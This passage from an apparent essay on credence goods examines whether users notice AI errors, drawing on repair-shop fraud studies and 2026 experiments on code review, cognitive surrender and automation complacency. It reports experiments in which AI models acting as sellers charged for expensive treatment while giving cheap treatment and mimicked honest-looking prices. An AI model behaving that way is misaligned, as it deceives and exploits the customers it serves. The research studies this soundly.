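Computer repair shops also charged more when they expected less scrutiny. In a 2016 study by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, undercover customers took computers with a faulty memory module to 61 Austrian shops. The fault produced a clear error message, so any competent technician should have recognised it. The average price was €70 when customers just asked for a bill and €129 when they added that they needed it for an insurance company. Kerschbamer and Sutter attribute about a third of the increase to unnecessary repairs and the rest to overcharging for working time. An employee using an AI product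 that the company pays for may similarly have little reason to check whether it is worth the money.

A 2012 study of car repair tested more directly whether the prospect of repeat business improves quality. Henry Schneider made 91 undercover visits to garages in a car with several defects, including a loose battery cable and low coolant. Mechanics missed at least one defect in about 80% of cases, and about 30% of cases involved completely unnecessary repairs. On some visits Schneider claimed to be moving away and had boxes in the back of the car, while on others Schneider gave a nearby address and asked about an ongoing relationship with a local mechanic.

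Kerschbamer and Sutter report that the promise of future business did not improve the diagnosis or the repair recommendations. It did lower the average diagnosis fee, from $59.75 to $37.70. It makes sense that the garages competed for repeat business on the fee, because a customer can easily see it but may never learn about a defect the mechanic missed. However, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) point out in an earlier version of the taxi study that Schneider could not rule out incompetence. Some mechanics may have missed faults because they didn't know how to find them, and the promise of future business would not change that.

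The evidence on medical care is similar, though less relevant to repeat business. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) ran a field experiment with dentists and found over-treatment in 28% of recommendations, according to Schwarz's lecture slides *Credence Goods*. Dulleck et al. mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This gap is what one would expect if surgeons were more careful with patients who could question their advice, though doctors' families may differ from other people in many other ways.

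Reputation and competition did help in some real markets. Rasch and Waibel used data from undercover checks of German garages and found that garages with more competitors nearby overcharged less. Overcharging was more common near motorway exits, where garages see more one-time customers. It was also more common among garages in financial trouble, which suggests that competition can increase overcharging if it puts firms in financial trouble. The checks measured only billing for repairs that garages hadn't done, which was rare, at 4.5%.

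Erlei (2025) reports in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* that online ratings also improved outcomes for customers in a 2023 field experiment on repair prices by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, but self-diagnosis did not. This is good evidence that sellers care what customers tell each other. But customers can compare the prices of similar repairs much more easily than they can find a mistake in an answer that looks right.

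Customers may also reward a result they like over an accurate one. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) studied vehicle emission inspections in California, where a garage could gain repair work by failing a car. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. This discourages garages from inventing faults, but it also gives them a reason to pass cars that pollute too much, since the driver is happy with the result and may never learn it was wrong.

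### AI sellers and AI buyers

Erlei ran the four-seller game with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, as the sellers. Erlei told the model to maximise the seller's earnings. The players met only once, so sellers had no future business to protect. With no rules, the model gave every customer the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one, while most human sellers in the same game were honest.

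Human buyers were somewhat wary of AI sellers. With no rules, 66% chose to buy from human sellers and between 44% and 50% from AI sellers. Their caution didn't protect them enough. A group of four buyers earned 3.6 in total from the basic version of the AI, compared with 7.4 from human sellers and 6.4 if they had stayed out of the market. With liability, buyers were about equally willing to use human and AI sellers.

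Erlei also gave the model data on 300 decisions from the human game. Under verifiability, the model then set prices of 4 and 8, which have equal markups and so suggest that a seller has no reason to cheat. The share of people who bought from it rose to 67%, about the same as for human sellers. But it still gave everyone the cheap treatment, even though it gained nothing by doing so. Buyers had relied on equal markups as a sign of honesty, which works fairly well with human sellers, but the model had adopted the pricing without the honest treatment that usually goes with it.

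Buyers did much better when they could see an AI seller's goal. In another version, human sellers could hand their decisions to the AI and choose its goal. With no rules and the goals hidden, 53% of buyers picked an AI that served only the seller, probably because its prices were lower. Once Erlei revealed the goals, this fell to 11%, while the share picking an AI that maximised the combined earnings of buyer and seller rose from 20% to 58%. The market's efficiency rose from 52% to 74%. So buyers will avoid a bad seller if they have a reliable sign of the quality they can't observe directly. In the experiment they could trust the sign completely, because Erlei gave the model the same goal that buyers saw. A company's description of its own AI is less reliable, since the company may exaggerate or not know how the system will behave.

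People may also leave the choice of seller to an AI, which could in principle check more carefully than they do. Erlei and Meub tested this over 16 rounds with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, as every buyer and seller. Prices started high and few buyers traded, but within a few rounds prices fell and almost all buyers traded. The buyers chose mainly on price and paid little attention to whether a seller had an incentive to cheat. When there were no rules and buyers could not recognise sellers, GPT-5.1 sellers given no particular goal intended to under-treat almost every big problem. In the human experiment, sellers under-treated 73% of them.

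Letting the AI buyers recognise sellers had mixed effects. When the sellers had no particular goal, they cheated slightly less, and the four buyers together earned $184 over the 16 rounds instead of $103. When the sellers were instructed to maximise their own earnings, the buyers earned $55 if they could recognise sellers and $160 if they could not. The buyers who could recognise sellers kept buying from ones who cheated them, though they could have had $102 by staying out of the market.

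The AI buyers weren't always worse off than people, because they drove prices down further, and in several versions this more than made up for the extra cheating. The lower prices didn't make sellers more honest, but changing the sellers' goals did. Without rules, sellers that cared about fairness or about combined earnings under-treated only about 2% to 6% of big problems, though those that cared about combined earnings lost money on average.

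Newer models may be better buyers, and a developer could tell them to track each seller's failures. GPT-5.1 answered all the comprehension questions about the game correctly but didn't track sellers' failures unprompted. The buyers also saw their earnings after each round, so they had better information than an AI shopping for legal advice normally would.

### How far an AI company resembles a repair shop

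An AI company faces some of the same temptations as a repair shop, and how it charges affects which ones. A customer on a flat monthly subscription pays the same however much computing an answer takes, so the company saves money by doing less, which encourages under-treatment. If the customer pays for the amount of computing used, the company has a reason to do more than necessary, more like a mechanic who charges by the hour.

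The biggest difference is that the seller in the game always knows which treatment the buyer needs, while an AI company often doesn't know that an answer is wrong. This makes deliberate fraud a smaller part of the problem, but honest sellers also protect buyers less, because even a scrupulous company can't hold back an error it hasn't noticed. It can pay for more testing, but it is tempted to pay for too little because customers may not notice the difference. Schneider's garages may be a better comparison than the Athens taxis, because a garage that missed a defect could have been dishonest or could have failed to look hard enough.

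When sellers differ in skill and can make honest mistakes, reputation can discourage them from reducing errors. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024) describes an experiment in which sellers could pay for an algorithm to help with diagnosis. More able sellers were significantly less likely to buy it. The proposed explanation is that working without the algorithm let them stand out from less able sellers. An AI company might have a similar reason to avoid warnings or extra checks that make its product look less capable.

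AI companies also work on a much larger scale. A mechanic's mistake usually harms one customer, and the next garage may make a different mistake. A fault in an AI model can affect everyone who asks a similar question, which makes the fault easier to discover. A garage that gets one job in a thousand wrong may never hear about it. A company that answers 100 million questions a day with the same failure rate makes 100,000 mistakes a day, so even if users notice only one in a thousand of them, the company could get 100 complaints a day. If it traces the complaints to a common cause, it can fix the problem for everyone at once. Until then, the other 99,900 wrong answers a day will go unnoticed.

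## How often do people notice an AI's errors?

In the subscription example, how much the company would spend on quality depended heavily on whether users noticed 10% or 80% of its failures. Several experiments published in 2026 give some idea of where real people fall in that range. In most of them, researchers showed people AI output with known errors and counted how many they caught.

### Bugs in code that passed its tests

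In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people build short Python programs with an AI coding agent that edited the code at their request. Each person did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another and code with a visible failure for the third, in an order that varied between participants. Code with a visible failure failed an automatic test and came with a comment exposing the problem. Code with a silent defect passed the test. Participants had to pass the test before handing over their code, but the instructions warned them that it covered only basic functions and that a pass didn't guarantee correct code.

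One program, for example, had to total each member's charges, subtract refunds and account for cancellations. The faulty version ignored refunds. Participants could expose this error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Another program had to merge overlapping class times, and its faulty version also merged classes that ran back to back.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). In four other tasks they noticed the defect but didn't manage to fix it, so they noticed 45% of the defects over both rounds. The share noticed is more relevant to market discipline than the share fixed, because customers can leave over a bug they can't fix.

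People who missed a defect seldom suspected it. After each task, participants rated their confidence that the program met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived (79%), they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 when the defect survived and 4.30 when they had fixed it. Someone that sure of a program has no reason to cancel a subscription or complain to the company.

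The detection rate varied widely between bugs. Nine of 12 people fixed the missing refunds but only one of 12 fixed the back-to-back classes, although average confidence was above 4 for both. A different set of six bugs could easily have produced a much higher or lower overall rate.

In most of the misses, participants had checked the agent's work. They did more than run the required test in 65 of the 71 tasks, but the extra check was often too general to help. In 23 tasks it was something like rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 they looked into a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those checks produced evidence of the defect. Five times, participants had this evidence and didn't see what it meant.

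Participants did extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but they did better in the second because they aimed the checks and understood the results better. Between the rounds, the researchers showed everyone how their first three programs had performed. One participant who had failed a task said this "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may have helped too. Ordinary users don't get a report on the errors they missed, so the first-round figure of 28% is probably closer to everyday use than the second-round figure of 51%.

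Programming skill seems to have made a large difference. Beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The beginners' figure comes from about two fixes in 12 attempts. People who often delegated work to AI agents were not measurably better at catching the agent's mistakes.

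This only partly supports Schwartz and Wilde's idea that informed customers protect the rest. The skilled programmers could put some pressure on the company over bugs that beginners never see, but even they left about two in five unfixed. The less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so they had little reason to ask someone more skilled for help.

### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

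A user who has just seen an AI make an obvious mistake might check its next answer more carefully. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one person recalled that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". If this reaction is common and lasts, obvious errors help users find the ones that are harder to notice.

In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came right after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11 (9.1%). A single success seems to have been enough to make them relax. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty.

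However, the second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues describe the result as suggestive. Also, participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed it about 39% of the time. If the failure had made people more careful and the effect had then worn off, detection should have fallen back to around 39%, not to 9%. Chance probably accounts for part of the drop. Overall, participants caught about as many silent defects before the visible failure as after it, so at best the failure helped them catch defects only in the next task. People also tend to check less as a system keeps working, and they get few reminders to check if it rarely fails visibly.

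### How an average can hide missed errors

AI help can make people worse at catching an AI's errors without making their overall results look worse. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. They chose questions that both people and AI models often get wrong, such as whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or whether a statement about a culture was true.

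Some participants answered without help, while others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order, and participants couldn't see which one was the model's top answer. At least three people in each group answered each question, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

People got 62.5% of the questions right alone and 61.7% with help, so the help seems to have made almost no difference. But on the questions that Sonnet itself got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On the questions Sonnet got right, it rose by 7.3 percentage points. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, so the small gain applied to almost twice as many questions as the large loss. For every 1,000 questions, the percentages work out like this:

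| Correct answers | On the 653 questions Sonnet got right | On the 347 questions Sonnet got wrong | On all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| People with Sonnet's suggestions | 546 | 71 | 617 |

People gained 48 correct answers in the first group of questions and lost 56 in the second, for a net loss of eight. That total doesn't show that people had corrected 44% fewer of the AI's errors.

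The average looks even better if the AI is more accurate. Suppose Sonnet had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way on each kind of question. Its help would have raised their overall accuracy from about 74% to about 80%, but the share of its errors that they corrected would still have fallen by 44%. These users would be right to keep the product, since it makes them more accurate. But they would put less pressure on the company to fix the remaining errors, because they would notice fewer of them.

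In a second form of help, Google's Gemini split each question into parts and usually filled in answers for people to review. The effect was similar. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong by itself fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

Showing people a list of alternatives rarely protected them from a wrong answer. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong and another answer on the list was right. Among people who chose from the list, only 11% picked the right answer on the questions about deception, and 16% on questions about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. People couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's favourite, so they must have found the wrong answer or its explanation more convincing.

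This comparison leaves the exact size of the drop uncertain. The groups took part in separate studies, and there is no record that the researchers assigned people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The people without help never saw the AI's answer, so the 36.7% measures how often they could have corrected it, not how often they noticed a mistake in an answer they were reading. On two of the eight sets of questions, the Sonnet that people were compared with could search the web but the one that advised them could not, so some people may have received worse advice than the answers used in the comparison. Still, a similar drop appeared with two models and two forms of help.

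### Wrong answers that people could have checked

Perhaps people miss AI errors mainly because the work is hard to judge. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer but that most adults can check in a minute or so. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

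Participants could ask an AI assistant for help as often as they liked, and they did so on about half of the puzzles. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, participants who got a wrong answer from the assistant followed it 79.8% of the time. In the second, they did so 72% to 75% of the time, and a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made little difference. Across all three experiments the figure was 73%, according to Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking*.

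Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". The 80% overstates how much harm the AI did, because many people would have chosen the same tempting answer by themselves. Participants got 45.8% of the puzzles right without the AI, 71.0% when it was available and gave right answers, and 31.5% when it was available and gave wrong ones. The wrong answers therefore lowered their accuracy by about 14 percentage points. But the 80% is the figure that matters for market discipline, because a user who would have made the same mistake as the AI is as unlikely to notice it as one who trusted the AI blindly.

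Having the AI also made people more confident. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 77% with the AI and 65% without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. Someone who admits to not knowing might look for another source.

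These puzzles show that an error can be easy to check and still go unnoticed. A person could test the ten-cent answer by adding 10 cents to $1.10 and seeing that the total is too high. Sorting AI uses by how many errors users could find therefore gives only an upper limit on how many they will notice.

### Does looking it up help?

A more careful user might search the web before trusting an answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested this with 106 freelancers, who answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language, and the participants were not experts in any of these. They gave a first estimate, read a long answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, researched the question online and then gave a final estimate. About half also received a list of questions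 from the same model, meant to help them check its claims.

Participants in both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The extra list of questions gave no overall advantage. A likely reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. For example, someone who has just read a good argument that a contract is invalid may search for reasons contracts are invalid, and will probably find some.

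Participants often had good reason to become more confident, because they knew the AI was usually right. But their research didn't reliably make them less confident when the AI was wrong. The conditions were also fairly favourable, since the freelancers had signed up for a study about checking AI answers, had time to do it and were paid. Most people who ask a chatbot about a contract will check less.

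In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-3.5 before answering. Those who only chatted with it got 69% right, while the model alone got 75%. They would have done better by accepting all of its answers, so on balance their doubts were a poor guide to its errors. People who also saw short arguments for both possible answers got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

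Some earlier research found that people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed one such study, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, and suggest that some of the gain on factual questions may have come from people answering the questions they knew and trusting the AI on the rest. This is a sensible way to get more answers right, but it catches the AI's errors only on subjects the user already knows, so a tenant who asks about eviction law because they don't know it will catch almost none.

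### Teachers and doctors

Professionals should be better placed to catch errors in their own field. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether an AI label would stop teachers from correcting a mistake they could see. They showed the teachers identical student work with a mark that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient, and told some that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

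Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a study in which more than 1,300 teachers in Greece reviewed marks. They corrected lenient marks at similar rates whether or not the marks were labelled as coming from an AI, but they were less likely to correct a harsh mark if they thought an AI had given it. This widened the "grading fairness gap", a measure of how unfair the marks remained after the teachers' revisions, by 22%. Rigissa Megalokonomou's explanation is that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence".

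Both groups of teachers saw the same work, so the difference came from their willingness to overrule the AI, not their ability to judge the work. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate qualifications and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. Technical confidence and extra education therefore don't guarantee more scrutiny, even though programming skill helped people find bugs. The harm here also falls on students rather than the software's users. A student with an unfairly low mark has a strong reason to object, but the school decides whether to keep the software.

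Doctors miss many errors too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted, and a similar share of the omissions.

Professionals sometimes trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. A sceptical user may reject more wrong answers, but will also reject right ones. If customers leave over correct answers they thought were wrong, the company learns little about how to make its product more reliable.

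The most encouraging result comes from *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026). Twelve people with teaching experience first scored a set of teaching videos on their own, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had planted errors among the AI's scores. For a randomly chosen pair of one wrong score and one right score, there was a 77% chance that participants agreed less with the wrong one, compared with 50% for guessing. This is far from perfect, but it shows that people can view an AI's work critically under the right conditions. In this study, participants had already formed their own opinion of every video and had been told to "verify, don't copy".

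### Comparing the studies

| Study | What people judged | Who they were | Did they know to check? | How often the AI was wrong | What they caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | AI-written Python programs | 36 people, mostly intermediate programmers | Yes, the instructions warned that the test was incomplete | Silently in a third of tasks, visibly in another third | Fixed 28% of silent defects in round one and 51% in round two |
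| Shi and colleagues | Questions about facts, deception and safety | 416 online workers | Their task was to answer correctly | 35% of questions | Right on 21% of the AI's errors with its help, 37% without |
| Shaw and Nave | Short reasoning puzzles | Laboratory and online participants | No, using the AI was optional | About half of puzzles | Rejected about 20% of wrong answers they had asked for, or 42% with pay and feedback |
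| Recchia and colleagues | Law, surgery and Lojban | 106 freelancers without expertise | Yes, research was part of the task | A minority of questions | Became more confident in wrong answers after research |
| Goulas and colleagues | Marks for student work | Over 1,300 teachers | Their task was to revise the mark | Every mark | Corrected fewer harsh marks if the label said AI |
| Biro and colleagues | Draft messages to patients | Physicians | Their task was to review the drafts | Researchers planted the errors | About a quarter to a third |
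| Dong and colleagues | Scores for teaching videos | 12 people with teaching experience | Yes, "verify, don't copy" | 26 planted errors among 120 scores | Told wrong scores from right ones fairly well (77%, against 50% for guessing) |

The last column mixes several measures, so it can't be used to rank the studies. Where studies report the share of errors caught, it is mostly between 20% and 50%. In the subscription example, the company would spend up to $2.43 of every $10 of margin on quality if users caught 20% of errors, and up to $5.57 if they caught 50%. Users who notice errors at these rates would put real pressure on a company, but not enough to make it pay for expensive improvements.

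### Why ordinary users may notice less

The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than a successful product usually is, which made checking more worthwhile. Suppose a check takes five extra minutes and always finds the error. If a third of tasks contain a silent error, as in the coding study, a user spends an average of 15 minutes checking for each error found. If only one task in 100 contains an error, the user spends more than eight hours. A busy person could reasonably decide not to check, especially if most errors do little harm.

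The participants also had more reminders to check than ordinary users do. In the coding study, they wore glasses that recorded where they looked, and after every task they rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. The physicians' and teachers' only task was to review, whereas someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email usually wants to send it and move on.

Researchers can only plant errors they know how to recognise. Dong and colleagues went further and kept only errors that a viewer could confirm from the video without outside knowledge. This was sensible for their purpose, but it excludes many of the errors that matter most for credence goods, such as bad legal advice on a question where lawyers disagree. Experiments seldom include such errors because nobody could score the results.

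### Why they may notice more

Other features of the experiments lower the detection rate. The researchers designed the silent defects in the coding study to pass the test, and the wrong answers in the puzzles to be tempting. Real products also fail in obvious ways, and the detection rate in the subscription example covers all failures. If participants in the coding study noticed every visible failure, as they almost certainly did, they noticed about 73% of all failures. That figure depends on the researchers' even mix of visible and silent failures. With nine silent failures for every visible one, the same people would have noticed about 51%.

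Higher stakes would probably make people check more. One participant in the coding study said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have put more effort into a serious task. In the third experiment by Shaw and Nave, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. This is a large improvement for a small reward, though the feedback may have contributed more than the money. Even with both, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

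A programmer whose job depends on the code should therefore catch more errors than these volunteers did, and a company that buys AI for thousands of employees can afford proper tests. Having more at stake helps people less if they don't know enough to use the extra effort well. The freelancers who researched surgery and contract law put in a good deal of work, and it made them more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones.

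Real users also have more time to notice errors than participants in the experiments, which counted only errors noticed before participants handed in their work. If a billing program ignores refunds, a customer who is owed money will eventually complain. Some silent failures therefore come to light after weeks or months of use. The customer who complains never knew that an AI wrote the code, and by then the programmer who accepted it may have forgotten.

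## Do users become better or worse at checking with experience?

People in experiments on error detection use an AI briefly, but a customer may use the same product for years. Experience could make customers better at checking, because they learn which tasks the product handles badly. It could also make them worse, because after 200 good answers, checking the next one closely may seem pointless. Psychologists and engineers were studying this problem in control rooms and cockpits decades before chatbots.

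### Watching a machine that usually works

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that once a computer runs an industrial plant, much of the work left to people is watching the computer and stepping in if something goes wrong, which they do badly. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators also stop monitoring a machine effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. The classic remedy was to make them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

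Managers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check its work. If the computer takes more into account than a person can, and decides faster, the operator can judge only whether its decisions seem "acceptable". Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Silent failures pass this kind of check because, by definition, they look acceptable.

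Bainbridge also worried that the problem would grow over time. Skills fade without practice, and the operators of early automated plants relied on what they had learned from running the process by hand. Later operators would never have learned it. Something similar could happen to programmers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the more skilled programmers caught more bugs, but someone who lets an AI write all their code for five years may lose some of that skill.

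Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system that usually works. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) report what they call the first empirical evidence of its effect on performance. Forty people used a PC flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the variable one.

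When participants only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This suggests that having other work to do was what made participants complacent. People who use AI at their jobs are often in the same position, since they hand over one task to get on with another. But a chatbot may be excellent at one task and poor at the next, which could keep its users more alert. Someone who uses it to write the same report every week won't get much of that benefit.

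Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also covers automation bias, a related problem in which people let an automated aid's advice replace their own judgement. They may miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it (an omission error) or follow wrong advice (a commission error). The review found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which also affected teams. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* did improve in their second round, but they had seen which errors they missed in the first, so they had more than practice to help them.

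### Skipping a check on purpose

Some of this reduced checking is perfectly sensible. Suppose a check costs k minutes and has a chance q of finding an error if there is one, and an error that gets through costs L minutes. If the failure rate is f, checking pays when

f × q × L > k

If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a five-minute check that finds 60% of errors is worth doing when an error would waste more than about 83 minutes. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the error would have to waste more than about 14 hours.

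In practice users don't know these numbers. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, on the "verification burden" of AI at work. Feigh says people usually know when something they are writing is finished, but it is less obvious when to stop checking, because they don't know whether an error exists, where it might be or what it would look like.

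In a lapse of attention, by contrast, the user means to check but reads the page without seeing the mistake. One way to tell the two apart is to raise the stakes. Someone who was saving time will start checking when errors matter more, while someone whose attention has lapsed may go on missing them. Both probably occurred in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, where pay and feedback helped but didn't solve the problem.

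The company gets no warning in either case. Even users who check as much as is best for themselves will check too little to discipline it well, because the user who checks does all the work, while everyone who uses the product benefits if the check leads to a repair.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. When targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, untrained people can miss 40% or more of them, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

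People can miss rare items far more often than common ones. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Thirty kinds appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted them only 27% of the time. Some of the gap may arise because players didn't know what the rarest items looked like, but AI users have that problem too.

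Mitroff, one of the researchers, points out that cancer may be present in about one mammogram in 100, while any particular sign of it is ten times rarer. Similarly, a chatbot may get 1% of contract questions wrong, but a particular mistake, such as overlooking an exception in a later clause, could be far less common.

The usual explanation, which Cox (2026) summarises in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, is that when targets are rare, people demand stronger evidence before they report one and give up sooner when they haven't found anything. They also raise fewer false alarms. Some laboratory misses may be hasty responses, since searchers can catch their mistakes when they are allowed to correct their last answer.

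The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Detection increased only when the researchers inserted bursts of frequent targets and told people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms.

Combining several people's judgements doesn't always help either. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), extra judgements reduced the miss rate in every condition except one with 10% prevalence, where individuals already missed more than half of the targets. If each person is more likely than not to miss an error, a majority vote among them will miss it even more often.

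These studies mostly tested people on images, so their exact figures shouldn't be applied to someone reading a legal summary. But reading for errors also involves deciding how hard to look and when to stop, and the rarity of errors probably affects those decisions in much the same way.

### Why a better product looks better than it is

Suppose an AI product's failure rate falls from 10% to 1%. Its users respond by checking less carefully, and the share of failures they notice falls from 60% to 20%. They then notice failures in 0.2% of uses, down from 6%. Failures therefore appear to have become thirty times rarer, when the actual drop was tenfold.

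| | Failures per 1,000 uses | Share noticed | Noticed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original product | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Improved product, relaxed users | 10 | 20% | 2 | 8 |
| Product slips back, users still relaxed | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |

Users are still much better off with the improved product, since they miss 8 failures per 1,000 uses instead of 40. Checking less carefully does more harm when the improvement is small. If the failure rate fell only from 10% to 8% and detection fell from 60% to 40%, users would notice about half as many failures but miss 48 per 1,000 uses instead of 40.

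Complacency also changes how much the company gains from each improvement. The first improvement removes 58 noticed failures per 1,000 uses, slightly more than the 54 if users had stayed alert. After that, even making the product perfect would remove only 2 more, compared with 6 for alert users. Market discipline may therefore work quite well while a product is often wrong but weaken once it becomes fairly good, even if the remaining errors are serious.

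The last row is the most worrying. A company with a good record could switch to a cheaper model overnight, while its users' habits would take longer to change. Until they became more careful, they would miss twice as many failures as they did with the original product but notice only a third as many. They might well realize that something had changed, since they would notice ten times as many errors as they did just before the switch. But customers who remember the original product could still think the current one was an improvement, because they would notice fewer errors than they did then.

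### People can also be too hard on a machine

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015, however, that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than they do. This tendency, called algorithm aversion, should help customers discipline a company, because each error they notice drives more of them away.

People rate an AI much lower for errors they see. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated AI systems meant to detect people near trains. They gave ratings of about 95 when detection was perfect, around 70 when the AI missed people who were barely visible, and lower still when the misses were implausible. But they didn't have to decide whether to keep using the AI.

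In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

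Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate and didn't mind risk would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants were wary of the tool from the start and bid less than this, especially when it had made only one error. But they reacted rather weakly to how often it failed. Four extra errors lowered their bids by 6 cents, while the expected reward fell by 20. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so.

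Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. This differs somewhat from the train study, where implausible misses did more damage. Perhaps people care more about an implausible mistake when it could kill someone.

Algorithm aversion is not universal. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which people preferred algorithms to human judgement, and note that reliance depends on factors such as whether the task seems objective and whether people can override the algorithm. Much of the older evidence comes from simple tools that recommend one of a few options, so it may be a poor guide to how people behave when they work with a chatbot for hours.

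Complacency and algorithm aversion can coexist, because complacency makes users less likely to notice a failure, while aversion makes them more likely to leave once they notice one. In the subscription example, if complacency cuts the detection rate from 60% to 20%, users who notice a failure must be three times as likely to leave to keep the same pressure on the maker. Bainbridge saw both tendencies in control rooms. Operators stop watching a reliable machine, but she warned against adding artificial failures to keep them alert, because they would then stop trusting it.

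Aversion can lower the detection rate among the customers who stay. Suppose half of a product's customers notice 80% of failures and the other half notice 10%. With the low-quality product from the subscription example, the careful customers leave at 4% a month and the others at 0.5%. After two years with no new customers, the careful ones make up 30% of those who remain, and the average detection rate has fallen from 45% to 31%, although no customer has become less careful.

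### What people do with AI now

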